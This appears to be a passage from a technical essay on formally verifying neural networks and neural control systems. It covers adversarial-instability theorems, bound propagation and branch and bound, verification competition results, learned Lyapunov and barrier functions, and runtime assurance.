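An accurate description of a network can show that the network is unreliable. Image classifiers, for example, often change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2025) that this instability is unavoidable for some tasks if the network's size is fixed, even though stable networks for the same tasks exist.

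Their theorem covers certain yes-or-no classification functions with at least two inputs. If the number of layers and the number of neurons in each are fixed, and enough examples are drawn at random from a suitable distribution, then with high probability three statements all hold. First, some network of that size classifies every training and test example correctly. Second, for every network of that size, a single arbitrarily small perturbation of at most two input coordinates moves the output at least ½ away from the correct value on many of the examples. Third, some network of a different size is correct on all the examples and in a small region around each of them.

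Training with a fixed architecture cannot find a stable and accurate network here, because no network of that size is both. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither a different loss function nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) would solve the problem. Adding data does not help either and can make the problem worse. Only networks whose dimensions change with the data can be stable. Bastounis and colleagues trace the instability to features that correlate well with the correct answer but are themselves fragile.

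How far this applies to real systems is less clear. "Enough examples" means at least a constant $C$ times

$$\max\Big\{p^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\},$$

where $p$ is the permitted chance of failure, $q$ is the number of examples that the perturbation must affect, and the other factors come from the widths of the hidden layers. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons and $q = 1$, the bracketed term comes to about a million. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, it is about $10^{45}$. Unless $C$ is minute, no dataset will ever meet the condition for a network of that depth. The theorem also guarantees stability for the other network only within a distance that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. It establishes that stable networks can exist where standard training cannot reach them, without establishing that this is why today's image classifiers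 are fragile.

A second theorem in the same paper concerns networks that come close to minimising a standard training objective. In some cases such networks provably exist, but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute one with probability better than ½.

An engineer who hopes to describe an unstable network by contracts has a problem that better tools for reading the network cannot solve. Suppose the specification requires the answer to stay the same under small changes to the input. If the network violates this, any correct description will imply the violation, and the engineer will have to change the network.

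## Machine-checked proofs about a network's inputs and outputs

Programs can often settle whether a particular network meets its specification. An engineer gives the verifier a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $U$ of forbidden outputs. The verifier then tries to prove that

$$f(x) \notin U \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

or to find a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies in $U$. For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a certain photo of a cat by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, and $U$ every output that scores some other label at least as high as "cat".

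Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs. The verification problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools still make considerable progress by computing bounds on the output and, where these are too loose to answer the question, splitting the question into cases.

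### Bounds for one small function

Take the function

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

For $x$ between −1 and 1, the function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when $x$ is negative, so its true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic, which the first section applied to three neurons, gives a much wider range. The term $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 2 and the term $-x$ lies between −1 and 1, so it bounds the sum between −1 and 3. The sum could reach 3 only if $x$ were 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

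We can avoid this by bounding the ReLU with straight lines that still contain $x$. Between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$. Substituting this gives

$$f(x) \le (x + 1) - x = 1,$$

which is the exact upper limit, because the two $x$'s cancel. For the lower limit we need a line that stays below the ReLU, and $ax$ does so for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. Then

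$$f(x) \ge 2ax - x = (2a-1)\,x \ge -|2a - 1|.$$

With $a = 0$ or $a = 1$ the bound is −1, no better than the interval result. With $a = 1/2$ it is 0, which is exact.

Linear bound propagation applies the same idea to a whole network. It works back from the output one layer at a time, replacing ReLUs with lines, until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the inputs. The largest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find. A ReLU whose input has the same sign for every $x$ in $X$ is always on or always off, so it needs no approximation. Only ReLUs whose input can take either sign make the bound looser.

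CROWN is a well-known method of this kind. Its successor, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search for better slopes can stop at any time and the result will still be sound.

Some tools instead carry sets of values forward through the network. One kind of set is a zonotope, in which each quantity is a linear expression in shared unknowns. In our example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4$ for some unknown $e$ between −1 and 1, so $f(x) = 1/2 + e/2$, which again gives the exact range, 0 to 1. Each undecided ReLU adds an unknown like $e$, so a large network has many unknowns. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that limiting their number saves time but loses precision.

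The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the same $f$, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 3. A tool called Relusplitter produces hard test problems by rewriting a network into an equivalent one in which previously decided ReLUs become undecided.

### Splitting into cases

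A verifier can also find the range of $f$ by splitting on the sign of $x$. If $x \ge 0$, then $f(x) = x$, and otherwise $f(x) = -x$. Both cases give an exact range of 0 to 1. Branch and bound repeats this kind of split. It computes bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it picks an undecided ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as two separate problems. It drops each case that it can prove and splits the others again. In the worst case, it continues until every ReLU is fixed and the network is linear in each case. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time.

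Deep inside a network, "this ReLU is on" is a condition on a hidden number, so the verifier cannot simply shrink the range of one input. β-CROWN builds such conditions into the bounds. To see how this can work, take the case $x \ge 0$, where $f(x) = x$, and suppose we still used the full range from −1 to 1. The lower bound would be −1. But in this case $\beta x$ is never negative for any $\beta \ge 0$, so

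$$f(x) = x \ge x - \beta x = (1 - \beta)\,x,$$

and $\beta = 1$ gives the correct bound of 0. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, takes its name from the two methods.

Splitting was optional for $f$, but often it is necessary. Let

$$g(x) = f(x) - f(x - \tfrac12),$$

where $f$ keeps the same formula outside the original range. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $g$ is −½ when $x$ is negative, climbs to ½ as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, and stays there. Lines alone give a lower bound of −1 at best, however well we choose the slope. After a split on the sign of $x$, both cases give the exact bound of −½.

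Suppose a network adds $n$ copies, $g(x_1) + \dots + g(x_n)$, and we want to prove that the total never falls below $-n/2 - 1/4$. If a verifier leaves any copy unsplit, it must allow for that copy contributing −1 instead of −½, which is enough to make the proof fail. Each split doubles the number of cases, so a verifier that splits on the signs of the inputs needs $2^n$ cases, or 1,048,576 for 20 copies. Someone who knew that the network was a sum of 20 separate parts could prove $g \ge -1/2$ for each part using two cases, 40 in all, and add the results.

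This is the practical reason to want a hierarchical description. General-purpose verifiers have other ways to reduce the number of cases. For example, α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds without a split. It also processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. In the worst case, the number of cases can still double with each undecided ReLU.

### What verifiers have proven

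VNN-COMP, the neural-network counterpart of the software competition in the first section, has run every year since 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, each a set of related instances. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Networks in two other benchmarks had up to 67 or 68 million parameters, but only two inputs in one benchmark and five in the other.

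The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. Eleven teams had submitted 13 tools, and the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94 per cent) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

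| Network | Property | Parameters | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Right advice in given situations | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | Physical limits nearly respected | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Databases and video streaming | Small errors; larger input, larger output | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | Same label after small pixel changes | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
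| TinyImageNet classifier | Same label after small pixel changes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | Same label after small pixel changes | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Same label after small pixel changes | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the same 45 that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex in 2017. Verification then took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, three tools solved all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. Another benchmark turns 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the previous section did by hand. Four tools solved every instance of it, so NP-completeness is evidently no obstacle at that size.

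The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and left 77 of the 200 transformer instances undecided. Some of the VGGNet16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most ReLUs should stay either on or off across all the allowed inputs. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much.

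The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, give some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation with optimised slopes, but it never splits the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Hardware may explain part of the gap in proofs, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

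The 94 per cent depends on which instances the benchmarks include, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a verifier will answer a new question. A third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and without it the figure is 91 per cent. Other benchmarks favour harder instances. For TinyImageNet, for example, the proposers removed every image for which basic bound propagation already gave a proof.

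Engineers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. One network labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 per cent, which means it proved that the label stays correct for every change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent were certified. Across six such networks and 60,000 instances, the verifier failed to finish 2,994 instances within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

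### What the properties cover

Most of the image properties are local, meaning that each proof covers one picture and its close neighbours and doesn't apply to other pictures. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a box that lets each one move by 1/255 in either direction fills about one part in $10^{6468}$ of the space of possible images. Nearly all of that space is noise that no camera would record, but it also contains every real photo of that size. An engineer could run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives. A successful proof would show that similar pictures get the same label, but not that the label is correct.

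Tools can check properties over larger regions when a network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and some of their properties cover a whole class of encounters between two aircraft. Other benchmarks cover the entire state space of a small controller (discussed in "Proofs about control systems that contain a neural network"). A new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, also supports properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as monotonicity, which requires that a larger input never lead to a smaller output. In a new benchmark on monotonicity in the collision-avoidance networks, the tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

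A more basic limit is that somebody has to write down the forbidden outputs. In power-grid planning, the formula comes from physics. The network outputs how much power each generator should produce, and the property to check is that the power flowing into each point equals the power flowing out, within a tolerance. Researchers added these equations, including their sines and cosines, to the network as extra layers so that a verifier could handle them.

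Another benchmark contains networks that generate a camera image of a car at a requested distance. Ideally, a verifier would prove that the car in the image is at that distance, but nobody has a formula for what a picture shows. The benchmark therefore includes a second network that estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved this property for 8 of the 21 instances and refuted it for 12. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, and they could agree on an image in which a person would see no car.

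For a language model, the same workaround would be to train a classifier to recognise harmful answers and prove that the model never produces an answer the classifier flags. The guarantee would be only as good as the classifier, which is itself a trained network with no specification.

### Rounding errors and unsound proofs

The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Consider a network that adds 100 million to its input in one layer and subtracts it in the next. In exact arithmetic the network returns its input, so for inputs between 0.6 and 1 a verifier could prove that the output is always above 0.5. When the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, the output is always 0, so the proven bound doesn't hold for the actual program.

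Most networks do not contain such large constants, but small discrepancies still matter near the edge of the forbidden set. Even the order in which a machine adds numbers can change the result. The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding, so a bound can be slightly too tight. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that only approximately satisfied the specification. Ladner and colleagues point out that, under this rule, one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses it by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that borderline cases still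 depend on how the machine runs the network.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark built with counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find. Vibecheck, written largely by an AI model, gave none.

A tool with no recorded errors may still be unsound, because the organisers have no independent way to check its proofs. They learn that a proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark comes with known answers. For example, SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer states that these results are unsound, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect answers. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool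 called ACT claimed to have proven all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample.

Several groups are working on making neural network verifiers output witnesses, which many categories of the software competition require. Ladner and colleagues describe making witnesses compulsory as a longer-term goal. For now, most of these results are machine-generated proofs that no second program has checked.

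### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. They classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

Attention is one reason computed bounds can be wider than the true range. Suppose a token attends to two others, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, then gives each of the two tokens a weight between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, because the weights sum to 1. But interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6. In a network with many layers, such errors carry from one layer into the next.

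Layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, is also hard to bound. It divides a token's numbers by their spread, so if the bounds allow the spread to come close to zero, the bounds on the result can become enormous. The competition's transformers use batch normalisation instead, which after training only multiplies by and adds fixed constants, so it needs no approximation.

More precise methods keep track of the fact that attention weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this with a kind of polynomial set that also represents the products of uncertain quantities in attention scores. Softmax, layer normalisation and the nonlinear functions between layers still need approximations. The paper reports results for attention heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a text-processing transformer with about four million parameters, on sets of five sentences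 that paraphrase one another. It also sets out what would be needed to reach the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. Today's chatbots are larger again by a factor of hundreds or thousands. ("Formal checks of circuits and replacement networks" returns to certificates of this kind.)

None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that writes text. The closest are sentence classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters classifies a 30-number version of that list. The verifier checks only the second network.

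Each input set is the smallest box containing the numerical encodings of generated paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in 418 of these boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. Both kinds of result are hard to interpret, because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

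Reasoning about text directly would avoid boxes, but there are too many possible texts to test one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{94}$ different inputs of length 20. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which only runs the model and looks at its answers would, in the worst case, have to try a number of inputs proportional to that total. The paper concludes that proofs are practical only for sets of texts with a compact symbolic description, such as all strings that match a certain pattern. It also argues against training a model so that no small change to its input can have a large effect. Such training reduces accuracy and guarantees very little, because attention has to react strongly to particular inputs to be useful.

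Weaker guarantees are easier to scale to large networks. For example, the verifier NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to estimate how far outputs are likely to stray. Its guarantees are only probabilistic, and they assume that future inputs resemble the sampled ones, an assumption an attacker would try to violate.

### Verified properties as descriptions

The first of the four tests requires an error bound that holds on every input in a stated set, and a sound verifier provides this kind of guarantee. One benchmark applies verifiers to a simplified description of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Engineers approximated the network with a collection of linear formulas, each valid in its own region, and used verifiers to check that the network stays within a stated margin of the formula. The verifiers proved this in 59 of 60 instances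 and found a counterexample in the other.

This works because the combined network has only four inputs. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and two represent variations in the camera image. Dividing each input's range into ten gives 10,000 regions. Doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would give $10^{3072}$. The formulas also treat the controller as a single block and don't explain how it finds the centre line in the image.

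The verifiers do better than one might expect on the second test, that parts should combine. Bound propagation computes a range for every neuron, and each range is a small contract that combines with the others into a bound on the output. But the ranges hold only for one input set, so the verifier has to recompute them for the next photo. They also limit the size of a neuron's output without describing the neuron's function. In the example of 20 copies, a verifier could check all million cases without recording that the network is a sum of 20 identical parts.

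Results on the third test, size, are mixed. "The label never changes within this box" is a short statement, but its proof may consist of millions of cases and take up more space than the network itself. Results on the fourth test are good wherever engineers already had a specification, as they do for aircraft and power grids. Language models usually have no such specification, and making verifiers faster will not change that.

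## Proofs about control systems that contain a neural network

A proven fact about a network is more useful when the network is one block in a system whose other blocks already have equations. Take a machine whose state is a single number $x$, which should be kept near zero:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t.$$

If $u$ is zero, $x$ grows by a fifth at every step, so the plant (control engineers' word for the thing they control) is unstable. A neural network reads $x$ and chooses $u$. Suppose a verifier proves that $u = 0$ at $x = 0$, and that for every other $x$ between −10 and 10

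$$-0.9 \le \frac{u}{x} \le -0.5.$$

Dividing the plant equation by $x_t$ shows that $x_{t+1}/x_t$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. So $|x_{t+1}| \le 0.7\,|x_t|$, the state stays between −10 and 10, and $V = x^2$ falls to at most 0.49 times its previous value at each step. $V$ is therefore a Lyapunov function, and the system converges to zero from any starting state in that range.

Only the inequality on $u/x$ concerns the network. The plant equation and the Lyapunov argument are classical, and neither depends on how many layers the network has or how it works.

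The contract has to relate the output to the input. Knowing only that $u$ always lies between −9 and 9 is not enough, because a network that outputs 9 at $x = 10$ meets that contract and sends the state to 21. The inequality is hardest to prove near zero, where the verifier's bounds must be almost exact. Suppose the verifier can prove only that $u$ differs from $-0.7x$ by at most $0.2|x| + 0.01$. Then $|x_{t+1}| \le 0.7\,|x_t| + 0.01$, which guarantees that the state ends up within about 0.03 of zero but not that it converges to zero, and for many machines this guarantee is good enough.

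### Learned Lyapunov and barrier functions

It was easy to guess $V = x^2$ for a plant with one state. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, give a harder example with two states, where $\dot{x}$ stands for the rate of change of $x$:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2.$$

Every trajectory converges to zero, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system. For instance, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ increases at the point (10, 2), because $x_1$ grows at first, while $x_2$ is still large. The function $\ln(1 + x_1^2) + x_2^2$ is a Lyapunov function, but choosing the logarithm took insight, and there is no general method for finding such functions.

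Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as $V$. The training penalises $V$ if it isn't zero at the resting point, or if at other sampled states it isn't positive or doesn't decrease along the system's trajectories. $V$ could meet these conditions at every sample and still violate them in between, so a verifier then searches the whole region for violations. Any it finds go into the training data, and the loop repeats until the verifier proves that there are none. The proof only requires that $V$ meet the three conditions, so $V$ can be as opaque as the controller.

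Yarbrough and colleagues simplify the checking by using a ReLU network for $V$, which is linear within each region where the on/off pattern of its neurons stays fixed. In their two-state example, a candidate with eight hidden neurons divides the square where both states lie between −10 and 10 into 16 such regions. A linear function is lowest at a corner of the region, so checking the corners is enough to show that $V$ is positive. The slope of $V$ is also constant in each region, so the only nonlinearity left in the decrease condition comes from the plant. This candidate failed in ten of the 16 regions, and each failure produced a new counterexample for the training loop.

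Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. They also prove that checking a $V$ of this kind is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case there is probably no short proof that a $V$ is correct, just as there is probably no short proof that a network is safe.

Nobody has checked $V$ outside the square, so the guarantee covers only starting states from which the trajectory could not leave the square without $V$ rising. The state (10, 10) is not one of them, because $x_1$ grows there at a rate of 90 and the trajectory leaves the square at once.

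*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a completed certificate for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three state variables. Both the controller and the Lyapunov function are networks with one hidden layer of 80 neurons. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region it was given, which proves that the controller stabilises the system at the origin.

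Three dimensions is not many. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports successful tests on six systems but notes that the computation needed for branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of states. Better algorithms can help, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half with a new technique. But if a verifier has to divide each axis into 100 pieces, each extra state multiplies the number of regions to check by 100.

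Safety often doesn't require a system to settle down, only to stay out of trouble, and for that engineers use barrier functions. A barrier function is nonnegative at every permitted starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and unable to go from nonnegative to negative while the system runs. Consider a car at distance $d$ metres from a wall, travelling towards it at $v$ metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so

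$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

is a barrier function for any controller that brakes fully whenever $B$ reaches zero. Researchers train networks to play this role too, and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the bounding methods of the previous section to them.

### Following a system through time

A verifier can also work without $V$ or $B$. It starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this until the time of interest. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe up to that time.

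The errors can grow even when the system is stable. Suppose the network in the first example computes exactly $u = -0.7x$, so each step halves $x$. If $x$ starts between 0.9 and 1.1, it lies between 0.45 and 0.55 one step later. A verifier that keeps only a range for each quantity computes that $1.2x$ is between 1.08 and 1.32 and $u$ is between −0.77 and −0.63, so it puts the next state between 0.31 and 0.69. This computed range is 1.9 times as wide as the starting range, even though the true range has halved. After ten steps the computed range is about 123 wide, while the true range is about 0.0002 wide.

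The verifier can avoid this problem by keeping the relation between $u$ and $x$. If it keeps the fact that $u$ is within 0.01 of $-0.7x$, the width at each step is half the previous width plus 0.02, and it never exceeds the larger of its starting value and 0.04. CROWN-Reach, an extension of the verifier α,β-CROWN to control systems, works roughly like this. It describes the plant by polynomials with an error term and substitutes linear bounds on the network into them.

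A reachability proof normally covers a fixed period, such as ten seconds, but engineers can sometimes extend it indefinitely. If all the states the system can reach at the end of that period lie inside the starting set, and the system's equations don't change with time, the same proof covers the next ten seconds, and so on forever.

### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify dynamical systems, has a category for systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. The largest controlled systems have 12 state variables. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so the networks are far smaller than some that tools can verify without the system they control.

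The benchmarks contain 23 separate properties to check. Between them, the tools proved 14, refuted seven and left two undecided. The table gives some of the results.

| System | States | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s when the car ahead slows | Proven by all four tools |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | Reach a set altitude within 5 s | Proven by two tools |
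| Airplane | 12 | Stay within limits on position and angle for 2 s | Refuted by three tools |
| Mobile robot | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Proven for both controllers |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Hold the pole almost still from 8 s to 10 s | Proven only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Undecided |

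Both undecided systems have only four states, so size alone does not explain the failures. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds must account for 500 passes through the network, each of which can add error. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension, or about 2.6 per cent of its volume. For the spacecraft, the simulated runs looked stable but CORA's reachable set exploded, much like the computed range in the example above. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition.

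Some of the proofs required a lot of computation. To verify the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds, and JuliaReach completed the proof only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or $10^{-12}$ of the volume. The returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, when five tools tried the same benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The main progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

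For the mobile robot, the training method greatly affected how hard the controller was to verify. The developers trained two controllers of the same size, one with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and the other by updating the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

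On a benchmark with a single pendulum, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into its target range on time, while the fourth, immrax, found a starting state from which it arrives too late. Both results are correct, because immrax models the network as reacting continuously, whereas the other tools model it as updating its output every 0.05 seconds. A correct description of the whole system must therefore include the timing of the connection between the network and the plant, as well as correct descriptions of both.

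### Collision avoidance

The networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, are also meant to run in a control loop. Engineers trained them to replace a large table of advisories. Katz and colleagues proved properties of single outputs, which does not establish that an aircraft repeatedly following the advisories will avoid another aircraft.

One of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, VerticalCAS, covers a related system in closed loop. The system uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, to advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. Another aircraft is between 129 and 133 feet below the pilot's, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at the end of each of the next ten seconds.

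An advisory leaves the pilot up to three choices of acceleration, so there are up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of choices. The specification covers all of them, but the tools simplified the problem by assuming that the pilot follows a fixed rule. For a pilot who always takes the middle option, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property for the two slower descents and refuted it for the two faster ones. For a pilot who always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer together, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it only for the slowest descent. This second rule may still not be the worst case over ten seconds, because moving closer now can trigger a stronger advisory sooner.

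No advisory could have prevented the refutations for the two faster descents. The strongest pull-up in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and is sinking at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot pulls up at once. The aircraft do not collide in the period the specification covers, because it covers only the first ten seconds and they start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation. The proofs and refutations are correct, but one has to work through the specification to find out what they mean for safety.

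### Controllers that see through a camera

All of these controllers receive their plant's state as a short list of numbers. A controller that steers an aircraft along a runway by camera receives images instead, and nobody can write down the set of images the camera might record when the aircraft is 3 metres left of the centreline. Engineers therefore treat perception as a separate block. One network estimates the position from the image, a controller acts on the estimate, and the perception network's contract limits the estimate's error.

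To see how this works, let $x$ in the first example be the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and suppose the estimate is wrong by $\delta$, which is never larger than $e$ in size. The controller's output is now $u = k(x + \delta)$ for some $k$ between −0.9 and −0.5, so

$$|x_{t+1}| = |(1.2 + k)\,x_t + k\delta| \le 0.7\,|x_t| + 0.9\,e.$$

Once the aircraft is within $3e$ of the centreline, it stays there. To keep it within 6 metres, the vision team has to build a network whose error never exceeds 2 metres. The contract can also allow larger errors far from the centreline, where precision matters less. If the error may be as large as $0.1|x| + 0.2$ metres, the same calculation gives $|x_{t+1}| \le 0.79\,|x_t| + 0.18$, and the aircraft settles within about 0.9 metres of the centreline.

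The control half of this argument is as rigorous as before. The perception half is harder, because neither of the usual methods shows that the network satisfies its contract on real images. Proofs were possible for the taxiing benchmark in the previous section because it replaced the camera with a system in which two numbers account for all the variation between images, but a real runway also has rain, shadows and tyre marks. Testing on real photographs measures how often large errors occur but does not put a bound on the error. If the error exceeds 2 metres in one frame out of a thousand and the camera takes ten frames a second, this happens every 100 seconds on average. One bad frame may do no harm, but bad frames are likely to come in runs, because glare from a low sun lasts for minutes.

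A realistic contract therefore has to include conditions, such as daylight and a dry runway, and an onboard system has to detect when they no longer hold.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also check a network while it runs. In the first example, a monitor could calculate $u/x$ at every step and, whenever the result falls outside −0.9 to −0.5, send $-0.7x$ to the plant instead. The stability proof would then still hold, although nobody has verified the network. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a complicated controller normally controls the system, and a simple verified one takes over if the system is about to leave the set of states from which the simple one can keep it safe.

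For the car approaching a wall, the simple controller brakes fully and the safe set is $B \ge 0$. The monitor has to act before the car reaches the edge of this set, because switching controllers takes time. Suppose the switch takes half a second, during which the network could still be accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second could cover 10.4 metres in that time, reach 21.5 metres per second, and need another 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene 56.6 metres from the wall, instead of the 40 metres that would be enough if the switch were instant.

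The monitor needs a sensor that fails for different reasons than the network's. If both get the distance to the wall from the same camera, glare can mislead both. The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to fly it to safety. Both requirements are reasonable for machines with a few measurable states, but they are much harder to meet for a system whose harmful states nobody can write down (see "What safety arguments for advanced AI need from such descriptions").

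### Learned components in aviation rules

Aviation regulators already certify software through a hierarchy of requirements. Engineers divide the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for its systems and then for its software, and trace each piece of code back to the requirement it implements. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements derived this way may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned component.

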